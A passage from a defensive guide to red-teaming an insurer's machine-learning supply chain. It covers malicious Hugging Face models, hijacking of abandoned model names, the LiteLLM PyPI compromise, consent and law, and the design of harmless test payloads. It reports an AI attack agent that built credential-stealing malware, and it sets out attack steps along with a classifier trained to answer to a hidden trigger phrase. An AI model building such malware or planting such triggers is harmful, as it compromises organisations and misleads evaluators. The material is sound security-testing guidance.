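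The scan also came two days too late for another campaign. On 24 November a new account published a credential-stealing program disguised as a small Llama language model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by the software security company JFrog. The program ran if a user let the repository run its own Python code, and it had two other ways to run that current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block. It collected environment variables and access tokens, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. The attacker needed no separate server, and the defenders would have seen traffic to a site that data scientists use all day.

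Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and published that machine's secrets. The secrets included a key for GPT-5.4 and traces of ARTEX, an AI agent built for carrying out attacks. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built and tested the model, but nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the security company Check Point's findings about the agent's other criminal users.

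### Abandoned names

A company can also receive a malicious model without anyone choosing a new one. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed as model sources. The group uploaded its own models under the old model names, and deploying them gave it access to the machines that ran them. On Google's platform the researchers reached a container with limited access, while on Microsoft's they got the deployed model's permissions. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

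The less visible version of this attack occurs after a company is acquired. If the company's models move to the new owner's account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so existing code keeps working and nobody updates it. If the old account is then deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and the code downloads the attacker's model. Google began daily checks for orphaned models after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025.

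This was a research demonstration and gives no evidence that criminals have used the method. The insurer can still easily check whether it is exposed by searching its code for model names whose owners no longer exist. Unit 42 recommends pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model instead of whatever the name currently points to. Pinning an earlier version would also have kept users from receiving the changed templates from Düzgün's first attacker.

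### The LiteLLM compromise

The incident with the widest reach involved LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. It involved no model file. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to 19 March 2026, when attackers with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner. The LiteLLM project used Trivy to check its own software.

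*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three causes of the LiteLLM compromise: the company's build system fetched Trivy without pinning a version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The malicious scanner could read those passwords. On 24 March the attackers published two versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

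The malicious versions gathered passwords, keys and tokens, encrypted them and sent them to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's. They then installed a program that would survive a restart, checked for further instructions and tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster. One version ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before administrators blocked the package. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed during a window of more than five hours. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the store and breaks the figure down by stage.

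These downloads are not infections either, and many were probably automated builds. But build systems often hold the passwords attackers want most. PyPI suggests that developers set their tools to ignore new releases for a few days, for example three, with exceptions for security fixes. That delay would have kept out both LiteLLM versions, and the Telnyx package that the same attackers compromised three days later.

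### Stolen logins and training platforms

Dholakia and Jaff's company lost control of a publishing account on a public store. An attacker could do similar damage inside the insurer with a login that can write to the model registry. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attacks that IBM's testing team, X-Force Red, has carried out in client exercises, all of which depend on valid credentials. In one, the testers start with a phishing attack, reach a data scientist's computer and take a cloud login from it. The login opens a notebook containing the password for MLflow, which holds the company's models. In another, they change code in a repository and wait for the training system to fetch and run it.

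Two of the seven attacks replace a stored model with one that runs code when it loads. On Amazon SageMaker, this required write access to the storage that holds the model files, but only read access to the platform itself. A company could tightly restrict access to its registry's settings and still leave the model files open to change. Hawkins recommends running this kind of test outside production systems.

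These are exercises, and Hawkins doesn't report how many clients were involved or how often their defenders noticed. Recorded criminal attacks on training platforms are scarcer than malicious packages or models. That may partly reflect poor visibility, since Hawkins and Thompson pointed out a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (January 2025). Stolen credentials can also lead to less damage than feared. When an intruder took credentials from Hugging Face in July 2026, the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

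### Comparing the entry points

The costs below are rough estimates from the work involved.

| Entry point | Evidence of real attacks | Cost of a test | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Repeated cases, with few confirmed victims | Low, if one employee imports the file | Import checks, and monitoring while a model loads |
| Dependency | LiteLLM reached many machines within hours | Moderate, because the package must not reach outsiders | Version pinning, and how quickly staff can list affected machines |
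| Stolen registry account | Attackers took over LiteLLM's PyPI publishing; the model registry version comes from tests | Low, once the control group supplies a login | Signature checks, and alerts when an approved model changes |
| Training platform | Mostly exercises by testers | High, because platforms differ and real models are at risk | Cloud logs, stored passwords and limits on each user's access |

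For most companies, a malicious dependency is probably the most likely of these attacks. Almost any machine learning team installs packages every day, and one malicious release of LiteLLM had about fifty times as many downloads in an afternoon as all five of Düzgün's models together. But a dependency exercise tests little that is specific to machine learning. Many companies have already practised for that kind of incident, while few of their analysts have investigated a model file.

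The insurer's own practices should count for more than the global record of attacks. If its build systems pin every package and wait three days before accepting a new version, an imitation of the LiteLLM attack may fail at the first step. If its data scientists download several new models a week and nobody keeps a list of them, an attack through a public model is the better choice. A company that trains all its models itself on one cloud platform has more reason to pay for the expensive option.

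### Starting inside or testing delivery

The red team also has to decide where the exercise begins. In a test that starts from an assumed compromise, the control group puts the red team in the position a successful attacker would have reached. The control group might load the test file itself or hand over a data scientist's login. Most of IBM's published scenarios start from a stolen credential in this way, although some include the phishing used to obtain it.

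Delivery is slow and depends on luck. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of the insurer's data scientists will find and load a planted model during a six-week exercise. The insurer would then have an 80% chance of paying for the exercise and learning nothing about its analysts. Planting a model in public also exposes strangers to it, which raises ethical questions. The LiteLLM figures suggest that a company should expect some attacks to get past its first defences, so it needs to know what happens after they do.

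However, an assumed compromise skips the part that Wood found weakest, since nobody at the insurer would have to decide whether to join an organisation bearing the company's name. The analysts would also have less to investigate, because a file that the control group copied onto a machine leaves no download record to trace. Managers who dislike the result can also say that the file would never have got in.

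A compromise between the two is usually better. An employee in the control group requests the test model through the normal import process, which creates the usual records and tests the check. If the check blocks the file, the red team records that it worked, and the control group lets the file through so the exercise can continue. This doesn't show whether staff would fall for a look-alike organisation. The insurer can find that out more easily by searching Hugging Face for its name and asking its data scientists which organisations they have joined.

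### A scenario for the insurer

The insurer's data scientists often download models from Hugging Face, so the red team chooses the November campaign that JFrog investigated. The campaign is recent, its steps are clear, and ThreatRoundup has mapped many of them to ATT&CK. The earlier steps fit ATLAS better. The first matches AML.T0058, which covers publishing a tampered model (PromptRiskDB, *Publish Poisoned Models*).

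The insurer's versions of PyTorch and Transformers already block two of the three ways in, so the red team keeps only the third, the repository's own Python code. It also leaves out the second fake model's search for the settings of a particular model-serving system, because the insurer does not use that system. It replaces every theft with something harmless.

| What the attacker did | Catalogue entry | What the red team does | What defenders should observe |
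|---|---|---|---|
| Published a fake model | AML.T0058 | Puts the test model in a private repository | Nothing, because this happens outside the company |
| Relied on a user to load it and allow its code | AML.T0010.003 and AML.T0011.000 | Has an employee in the control group request it as usual | A warning from the import check that the model brings its own code, and a record of who asked for which version |
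| Ran Python code during loading | T1059.006 | Runs the test payload, which records an agreed marker | A log entry that links the new activity to the model file |
| Took passwords and tokens | T1552.001 | Reads one false password that the control group has planted | An alert, because no legitimate program uses that password |
| Listed processes, hardware and storage | T1613 | Reads a short agreed list of system details | A log entry at most, since training software does this too |
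| Uploaded the results to Hugging Face | T1567.001 | Uploads only the marker, to a repository it controls | An upload from a machine that should only download |

The last row is the hardest for the defenders. A rule that flags unfamiliar websites will miss the upload, because the insurer's staff use Hugging Face legitimately. The web proxy that carries the company's traffic has to distinguish uploads from downloads. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking such uploads from machines that load models. If the insurer has already done that, the exercise should result in a blocked attempt and somebody asking why it happened.

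The red team also writes down how the staff should respond. An analyst should connect the upload with the model that was loading at the time, call the data science team and replace the false password as if it were real. The analyst should then list every machine that has a copy of the file and separate those that have probably loaded it from those that merely store it. Datadog advised companies affected by LiteLLM to make the same distinction between machines that had probably run the package and those that merely had it.

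Wood's experience suggests adding to the list that the analyst is expected to ask the data scientist whether this model had any reason to upload something. If the analyst asks only whether the activity came from loading a model, the data scientist can truthfully say yes, and the analyst may close the alert.

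## Permission, limits and ethics

The insurer can authorize an attack on its own systems, but its scenario also involves systems that belong to others. The test model is hosted on Hugging Face, the import process probably runs on rented cloud machines, and any partner that takes models from the insurer's registry could receive a copy of the test model.

### Who has to agree

Permission has to come from whoever controls the system, and a signed contract does not always settle who that is. In September 2019 two testers from the security firm Coalfire entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, at night. The state's court administration had hired them, and they carried a letter that said so. But the building belonged to the county, and the sheriff arrested them. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that the pair would receive $600,000 to settle their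 lawsuit.

The insurer's head of data science is too junior to approve the exercise alone, because it will take up security staff's time and may disrupt other departments. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires some financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing, a red team exercise on live systems based on realistic threats. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standards for these tests and requires the company's management body to approve the document that defines the scope.

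Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) advise in their testing guide for NIST that the owner of any outside network involved must usually consent in writing too. The guide dates from the early days of cloud computing, and large cloud providers now give much of this consent in advance through a published policy. Amazon Web Services, for example, has let customers test many of their own services without asking, but has required approval for tests that use an outside channel to control a compromised machine. The insurer's test payload only uploads a marker, but an exercise that went further could easily need approval, so somebody should read the provider's current policy before the red team writes its plan.

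A model hub is more awkward, because the insurer is only one of its many users. Uploading a text marker to one's own repository is ordinary use of Hugging Face, but uploading a file built to look malicious goes beyond that, even in a private repository, because the file is still on Hugging Face's servers. The control group should ask the hub's security team for permission in writing. If the hub refuses or doesn't answer, the insurer can keep the test model on its own server, though the import record will then show an unfamiliar address.

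Suppose the insurer also supplies its classifier to a company that handles its claims. Either that company agrees beforehand, with a named person who can recognise the file, or the control group makes sure the file can't reach it. Telling the company afterwards does not count as consent.

### What the rules of engagement contain

In NIST's guide, rules of engagement contain everything in an ordinary test plan and also authorise acts that company policy normally forbids, such as breaking into a system. The table shows what the insurer's rules might include.

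| Subject | What the insurer's rules might say |
|---|---|
| Systems | The import process, the model registry and two named data science machines. The claims payment system is off limits, by name and network address |
| Permitted acts | Load the test model, read the planted false password, upload the agreed marker |
| Forbidden acts | Changing any other registry entry, using real passwords, threatening or bribing employees |
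| Data | No customer records. The red team encrypts its notes and deletes them on an agreed date |
| Contacts | Two members of the control group, one of whom answers at any hour |
| A real intruder | The red team stops work on the affected systems, and resumes only with the control group leader's written approval |
| End | A fixed last day, then a signed list of everything the red team removed |

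The forbidden acts need the most careful wording. In its guide, NIST asks for prohibitions that leave "no room for interpretation". "Do not disrupt the business" would fail that standard, but an auditor can check whether testers obeyed a ban on changing any other registry entry. The European Commission bars testers from making uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupting critical functions, or adding systems to the scope without permission. The Commission based its standards on TIBER-EU, a method for these tests published by the European Central Bank. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), a contract should also exclude blackmail, threats and bribery of employees.

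The row about a real intruder is needed because the red team will search the same places an actual thief would. Under NIST's guide, the testers log each action with its time, tool, command and target. The log lets the company distinguish the testers' work from anyone else's, and it protects the testers if a system fails for an unrelated reason. The guide also suggests a one- or two-page letter of authorisation, with the name of somebody to call, that testers can show to staff who challenge them.

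Lawyers should read the rules before anyone signs them. Claims letters contain medical and financial details about people who have no part in the exercise, and a red team that records network traffic may collect employees' private messages. When a test could expose such information, NIST recommends considering a separate copy of the system with false data. It also warns that the copy usually differs from the real system, so the test may miss weaknesses. A reasonable compromise for the insurer is to test the real import process on a machine that holds only invented letters.

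### Why a control group is needed

Defenders who don't know about an exercise will treat it as a real attack and may take drastic steps. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) gives the examples of shutting down critical servers, notifying the company's supervisor and reporting the attack to the police. Somebody has to know enough about the exercise to prevent this. The European Commission therefore lists the defenders' activity among the risks the control group must assess, along with the testers' activity and the chance that the company will not fully restore its systems.

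The control group should still let most of the response run, since the response is part of what the exercise tests. The ECB wants the group to step in only when an escalation would harm the business or wrongly involve outsiders, and then to pause the test and reveal as little as possible. This works only if a member of the group is near the top of the chain through which staff report incidents. Otherwise, staff may report the simulated attack to the police before the group hears of it.

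European guidance calls for the group to be as small as possible, with enough knowledge of the business to judge risks and enough authority to act on them. At the insurer it might consist of the head of security, a lawyer, an operations manager and a senior data scientist. The data scientist is an unusual member and probably the one a company would forget, but is needed because few security managers know which systems copy models out of the registry each night.

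The ECB's estimates of weekly hours for each phase add up to between 412 and 954 hours for the group's leader alone over the 60 or so weeks of a full test. The members must also mislead their colleagues for months while doing their normal jobs. Under the guidance, they sign a confidentiality agreement, partly for their own protection.

Few companies have to do all this. Large banks that the ECB supervises directly must run such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's criteria cover only insurers with more than €1.5 billion in premiums and €10 billion in technical provisions, the money set aside for claims. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, and the testers must report weekly. A smaller insurer that wants to test one model file can use the control group and the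 written limits and leave out most of the paperwork.

### What the European rules say about suppliers

The European rules keep a test secret by informing only a few of the supplier's people. The ECB recommends an early, confidential conversation with a trusted contact and with senior management at the supplier. A few of its staff can then join the control group, preferably people who know the systems that the tested company uses. The European Commission allows the supplier's other staff to be treated as defenders who don't know about the test. This way, the supplier has consented and its analysts still respond as they normally would. The tested company remains accountable for the whole exercise.

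These arrangements assume a supplier with a contract and a senior manager who can keep a secret, such as a cloud provider or an outsourced security team. They don't suit a public package repository maintained by volunteers or a stranger who published a model.

### The law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In all three jurisdictions, a red team that stays within the system owner's authorisation is generally safe from the main hacking offences. The jurisdictions differ in how they treat people who test without permission. A red team should still know these differences, because if one of its files spreads beyond the authorised systems, the team is also acting without permission.

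The main American law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation and access that exceeds it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. The court left open whether a written rule alone can put an area off limits, so a red team should assume that its exclusion list can do so. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as testing designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve security. The policy is not a legal defence. The department can withdraw it without asking Congress, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

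A 2013 directive requires European Union countries to criminalise intentional access to computer systems "without right". According to its preamble, the directive does not impose criminal liability on people a company has assigned to test its security. The legality of good-faith research without such an assignment depends on national law. Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers who meet certain conditions, including prompt reporting. In December 2025, Portugal added a similar exemption that excludes methods such as phishing and installing malware. A researcher who plants a package in a public repository can affect machines in all 27 EU countries, and would be unwise to rely on the most generous national law.

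British law is the strictest of the three for researchers, but the government plans to reform it. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* protects computer material against unauthorised access or modification. Access is authorised if somebody entitled to control it consents, but a researcher without consent has no special defence. In a speech quoted by an MP in the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, security minister Dan Jarvis acknowledged that the Act can leave experts "feeling constrained". The government included reform in its programme for Parliament in May 2026, and *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, from the industry group CyberUp Campaign, called this "a genuine turning point".

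Days later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the draft defence covered only the scanning of internet-facing systems and required researchers to stop on finding a flaw, before confirming it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation qualified, about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000, and they had to do the testing personally. The draft did not address testing by AI agents. The government was reportedly worried that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Critics answered that several countries with looser laws had reported no trouble prosecuting criminals.

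On 9 December 2026 the government again promised a legal defence, this time so that security companies can test organisations' defences "without fear of prosecution". Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* notes that the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. The defence is not yet law, and KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) reports that the government has not published the bill. If the final version resembles the May draft, it will not protect a red team whose test model reaches a partner that never agreed to the test, because planting a file does not count as scanning.

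### Birsan's dependency confusion tests

Many companies write software packages for internal use and give them unique names. If somebody publishes a package with the same name on a public store, some build tools fetch the public one instead, which security researchers call dependency confusion. Alex Birsan described exploiting it in *Dependency Confusion* (February 2021), after finding internal names that companies had exposed by accident. Birsan's packages ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, and sent back details such as the machine name, the username and the folder they ran in. The companies paid over $130,000 in rewards.

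Birsan wrote that every targeted organisation had permitted testing, either through a public bug bounty programme or by private agreement. That is a better claim to consent than most public experiments have, but it is imperfect because permission to probe a website does not obviously include permission to run code on the company's build servers. The companies' payments suggest that they were content with what happened, but a researcher can't count on approval after the fact.

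Dustin Ingram, who helped run the package store PyPI, told the news site BleepingComputer that its administrators could not tell whether an uploader had a company's permission, and that projects like Birsan's burdened the volunteers who maintained the store. Anyone else who installed one of the packages also ran Birsan's code without agreeing to it. The code collected little, so the harm to them was probably slight. The burden on the volunteers was greater. Within days of Birsan's article, the security company Sonatype had found more than 150 copycat packages on npm, the main store for JavaScript.

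### The University of Minnesota's patches to Linux

Linux depends on maintainers, who are volunteers and company employees, to review changes that strangers propose. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent them a few patches under false names. The patches appeared to fix small bugs but would have introduced new weaknesses, and the researchers wanted to know whether the maintainers would notice. They said they revealed the flaw whenever a maintainer approved a patch, so that no bad code entered Linux.

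Nobody at Linux had consented to the study. The researchers asked the university's ethics board for a ruling only after others had raised concerns. The board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, although it tested whether particular people made mistakes. In April 2021, another member of the group submitted poor patches that maintainers took for a continuation of the experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on", stopped accepting the university's contributions and proposed removing its earlier ones.

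The researchers replied that the new patches had nothing to do with the study, apologised and withdrew their paper. They explained in their apology that "we knew we could not ask the maintainers of Linux for permission", because the maintainers would then have looked out for bad patches. But they could have asked one or two senior maintainers, who could have acted as a control group by keeping the secret, watching the patches and stopping any that went too far.

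The experiment did little technical damage, and most of the harm fell on people who had never seen the test patches. It made years of honest work by others at the university suspect, and volunteers had to review 435 past contributions from the university. Linux's technical advisory board reported in May 2021 that the great majority were sound, and that reviewers had caught or ignored the invalid test patches.

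### The PyTorch dependency

Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the daily test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept a genuine package of that name in its own store, but an unknown person had published another on PyPI, and the installer chose the PyPI version. According to PyTorch's notice, the false package collected the machine's name, its environment variables, the user's private login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. BleepingComputer counted more than 2,300 downloads.

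Neither PyTorch nor the people who installed it had consented. The person responsible told BleepingComputer that the aim was to find vulnerable companies and report the problem to them. The person said that earlier tests had collected too little data to identify the owners of affected machines, so this one collected more. They admitted that this was wrong, apologised and promised that the data had been deleted. They also claimed to have reported the flaw to Facebook on 29 December, and argued that a thief would have sold the data instead.

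Such reports would count in the author's favour. But identifying the company that owns a machine doesn't require a private login key, and BleepingComputer pointed out that the program checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, as malware often does to avoid analysts. The motive made little difference to the victims, because they could not verify the deletion and a careful one had to replace every key, as after a theft. Birsan and this author used the same basic method, and most of the difference in harm comes from what their code collected.

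### Does realism justify deception?

People who defend covert tests, including tests on public hubs, usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A company needs to know how its staff would handle an attack that they do not expect.
2. Staff who know about a test behave differently, so a warning destroys that information.
3. No less deceptive test would provide it.
4. The harm is small, and it falls on people who have agreed to bear it or who benefit from the result.

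The argument for secrecy is mostly sound when it applies to a company's own defenders. The European Commission gives the same reason, that staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual. An announced test can still show whether a tool records the right event, but not whether an analyst would read the record on an ordinary day. Employees haven't agreed to this particular deception, but a company can tell all staff that it sometimes runs unannounced tests, without giving dates. This makes the tests only slightly less realistic.

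Tests can harm staff more than planners expect. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent employees a test message that offered a $650 holiday bonus. The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reported that about 500 people responded and then learned they had failed a security test. GoDaddy apologised. An employer does not have to send a message just because a criminal might well send it. The European Commission requires the test plan to state ethical limits on tricking people, and lures about pay, illness or redundancy are good candidates for exclusion.

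Analysts can also suffer if managers read the report as a list of culprits. NIST's guide warns against using results to single out individuals. The usual remedy is to leave out names, but this works poorly in a small team where everybody knows who was on duty. A written promise before the test that the results will not enter anyone's performance appraisal is a firmer safeguard. The defenders also deserve to learn soon after the attack that it was a test. Under the European Commission's standards, the control group leader tells them once the active attack ends, and within ten weeks they review the whole attack with the testers.

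The argument fails on public hubs because strangers who download the model haven't agreed to take part in the exercise. Suppose a test model gets 200 downloads and two of them come from the insurer. The red team may have run its code on up to 198 machines whose owners are not part of the exercise. Deleting the repository doesn't remove those copies, and the download count doesn't show who has them. Some people will have passed the file on or converted it to another format.

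Supporters reply that the test payload is harmless and that the code can check where it is running, as Wood's did in 2023. Both precautions help, but the check has to run on the stranger's machine. If the stranger's company has good monitoring, its analysts will find a model that behaves like malware and may spend days investigating it, with nobody to tell them that it was a test.

Some supporters also argue that hubs and their users benefit when a test exposes a weakness. If they do, the hub's managers can agree to the test and supervise it. The insurer has already chosen a less deceptive option, in which an employee requests the model from a private repository. It would be useful to know whether a data scientist would have picked the file from a public page, but that does not justify involving 198 strangers.

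### A short test for a proposed exercise

A reviewer can put these questions to the people who propose the exercise and ask to see the documents behind each answer.

1. Who controls each system that the file could reach, and has each of them agreed in writing?
2. If a copy escaped, could the red team find it? If not, would it do nothing on a stranger's machine?
3. What does the exercise need to find out that a less deceptive one could not?
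4. Who outside the red team can stop it at any hour, and would that person hear about a call to the police before somebody made it?
5. Does the test collect anything that its purpose does not require?
6. When will the defenders learn the truth, and what have managers promised about how they will use the results?

If any owner named in the first answer has not agreed, the exercise should be postponed or narrowed. The same applies if the red team can neither recover an escaped copy nor be sure that it would do nothing. If the answers to the other questions are weak, the team usually needs a better plan and rarely has to cancel the exercise.

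## Preparing, planting and removing a harmless test file

A test file has to behave enough like an attack for the defenders to detect it, but it must do no damage if the exercise goes wrong. The red team therefore has to decide early how much the file will do. There are four levels of test, and most companies should start with the simplest. If nobody at the insurer notices a model with the wrong hash, there is little point in testing whether analysts would notice code running inside one.

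### Four levels of test

| Level | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature mismatch | Whether systems verify a model before they load it, and whether anyone reads the error | Anything about scanning or about code that runs on loading |
| Inert marker | Whether the scanner is on, opens the package and gets its alert to a person | Whether the scanner would catch a real malicious model |
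| One log entry on loading | Whether monitoring records the event, and what analysts do about it | Whether defenders would notice theft or an intruder's later steps |
| Full emulation in an isolated copy | Whether the tools record each step of a known attack | How busy staff respond on an ordinary day |

The mismatch test runs no code. The control group adds a model to the registry that differs slightly from the signed version, perhaps by one word in a settings file. If deployment systems load it, anyone who can write to the registry can swap a model unnoticed. The test should use a model that no live service needs, because a working check will block it from loading.

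The marker test uses an idea from antivirus software. The EICAR test file is a line of 68 characters that most antivirus products treat as a virus, although it only displays a message when someone runs it. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector.

A scanner that follows EICAR's definition would ignore those 68 characters inside several hundred megabytes of model weights, because the definition requires them to come first in a file of no more than 128 characters. The insurer therefore needs its own marker, such as a small text file packed with the model, and a scanner rule that treats that exact file as hostile. Whoever manages the scanners has to join the control group to write the rule.

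Whether a product detects a marker is limited evidence of how well it detects malware. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus-testing industry body AMTSO, describes the EICAR file as an installation check. A product that detects it may still miss real viruses, and a good product may ignore it because no vendor has to support it. Antivirus alerts also tend to name the EICAR file, which would reveal a covert exercise, so the insurer's rule should produce an ordinary-looking alert.

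In the logging test, loading the model runs code that only adds one entry to a log on an internal server run by the control group. Defenders can see the model-loading process open an unexpected connection. Detecting this connection is stronger evidence than missing it, because an analyst who notices one small connection would probably notice an attacker sending out a folder of passwords, while an analyst who misses it might still have caught the attacker. AMTSO considers it debatable whether simulated malware can ever be realistic enough for detection tests without being malware.

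The insurer's scenario also has the attacker read a planted false password and upload a marker to an outside site. The rules of engagement permit both steps on two live machines, but the control group decides to run them only in an isolated copy of the pipeline, which holds invented letters and has no route to the live network. There the red team can follow the attack step by step and compare the logs with the results expected from the scenario, although the tools on live machines may be set up differently.

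### A model that answers to an agreed phrase

The red team can instead test the people who evaluate models by changing what a model has learned. It trains a spare copy of the claims classifier on a few hundred extra invented letters that all contain an agreed phrase and are labelled "marine salvage", a category the insurer does not use. The copy then labels letters containing the phrase "marine salvage" and sorts other letters normally. The team saves only the weights, in safetensors format.

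The team then submits the copy for evaluation as if it were a release candidate. The control group makes sure nobody can release it, because a marked answer in production could misdirect a real customer's claim.

Evaluators need a fair chance of finding the change. If the phrase occurs in one of every 100,000 real letters, an evaluator who tries 2,000 letters has about a 2% chance of seeing it. With a nonsense phrase, the chance is practically zero. Almost any team would fail that test, so nobody would learn much from the failure. The red team should therefore leave evidence where a careful evaluator might look. The extra letters stay in the training data, the training record shows that the dataset grew, and the new classifier has a category that the approved one lacks. The exercise then tests whether evaluators compare a model with its records, which is reasonable to expect.

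### What the test payload may do

The test file needs five properties, and a reviewer who did not write the code should check each one before anyone plants the file in the live registry.

| Property | How the design provides it | What the reviewer tries |
|---|---|---|
| Reads no data or credentials | The code looks up only the machine's name and the date | Loads the model beside invented letters and a false password, and checks that nothing opened them |
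| Does not persist or spread | It starts no other program, changes no settings and copies nothing | Restarts the machine and compares it with an earlier snapshot |
| Acts only on named machines | It does nothing unless the machine's name is on a short list | Loads the model on a machine that is not on the list |
| Expires | It does nothing after an agreed date, and the control group can turn off the log server sooner | Sets the clock forward, then turns off the server |
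| The control group can recognise it | It has a known hash, readable code and an agreed marker | Gives a member of the control group three files and asks which is the test |

Before it does anything else, the code should check the date and which machine it is running on. If it can't determine either one, it should do nothing. The European Commission similarly requires testers to provide "scope and date kill switches". An error in the code should never stop the model from loading.

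The code should also contain the exercise's code name and a telephone number. An analyst who opens the file will learn that it is a test, but only after reading the alert, connecting it with a model and finding the right file. The control group can then ask the analyst to keep quiet and carry on as though the attack were real. If a copy gets outside the exercise, whoever finds it can call the number.

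Before the exercise starts, the red team gives the control group the file's hash, the server addresses and anything else that identifies the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) recommends this so that the group can tell the test from a real attack. It also suggests telling the group which addresses to avoid, because a visit from an office computer could alert the defenders.

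### Why the file stays in the company's own registry

Apart from the lack of consent, there are practical reasons to keep the file off a public hub. The insurer's registry can limit access to the file to a few accounts and record which of them downloaded it, so the control group can trace the copies. The private repository that the insurer first considered would still leave a copy on servers the insurer cannot inspect, and one wrong setting could make the repository public. The control group therefore has an internal server stand in for Hugging Face when an employee requests the model.

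Outsiders who find a test can also mistake it for a real attack. In 2025, the Indian security firm Seqrite reported that a new group with links to Russia had attacked KazMunayGas, Kazakhstan's state oil company. The company replied that the emails were from a phishing drill it had planned. Antoniuk (2025), in *Kazakh oil giant denies cyberattack, says incident was 'planned' phishing drill*, notes that a screenshot in Seqrite's report showed test accounts among the recipients, which appeared to support the company. A suspicious-looking test model on a public hub would be at least as easy to mistake for a real attack.

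### Why a leg-up is better than hiding the file

The import check may well block the test file on the first day. The red team could keep altering the file until the scanner accepts it, but it is better for the control group to give the team a leg-up by letting the file through, as the scenario already allows.

Making the test file evade scanners could take days, and the insurer would learn little about its own staff, since researchers have already shown that scanners miss malicious files. The insurer would also be left with a file that would be dangerous if anyone copied it and hard to find when it had to be removed.

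Real attackers disguise their files, so an exercise that uses only undisguised ones may make the scanner look more effective than it is. The red team's report should conclude only that the scanner stopped an undisguised file. A company that wants to know more can commission a laboratory evaluation of the scanner, separate from the test of its analysts.

Under the European Commission's definition, a leg-up is for testers who cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. The ECB does not allow a leg-up to give testers direct access to their final target or to disable security controls, so the insurer should not switch off its scanner or exempt the file from it. A member of the control group copies the file into the registry with every scanner running. If the registry's own scanner also blocks the file, the group can load it directly on one of the named machines.

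For each leg-up, the ECB wants the test plan to specify what it involves, who grants it, by what deadline and through what procedure. The deadline is useful because a red team that has spent a week on one obstacle will often believe it needs only one more day. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the testers' report then lists any leg-up or other allowance. Without that list, managers might think the file got past the import check without help.

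### Six weeks at the insurer

The control group chooses six weeks that avoid the end of the financial quarter, when an interruption would do the most harm.

| Week | Planned work | Decision for the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rehearse, first in discussion and then in the isolated copy | Is the file safe to plant? |
| 2 | Run the mismatch and marker tests, then request the test model | Does the file need a leg-up? |
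| 3 | Load the file on the two named machines | Has anything unexpected happened? |
| 4 | Let the defenders respond | Continue, pause or stop? |
| 5 | Debrief | What should change? |
| 6 | Remove every copy | Is the evidence of removal good enough? |

The rehearsal starts with a discussion. NVIDIA suggests talking through imagined incidents, such as an outsider changing files in an exposed model store. Participants are asked who is responsible for the models and whether those people would know about a change. At the insurer, the head of security and the senior data scientist name different people. The data scientist also mentions a job that copies the whole registry to a second site every night. The group decides to leave the job running and adds the second site to its list of places to clean.

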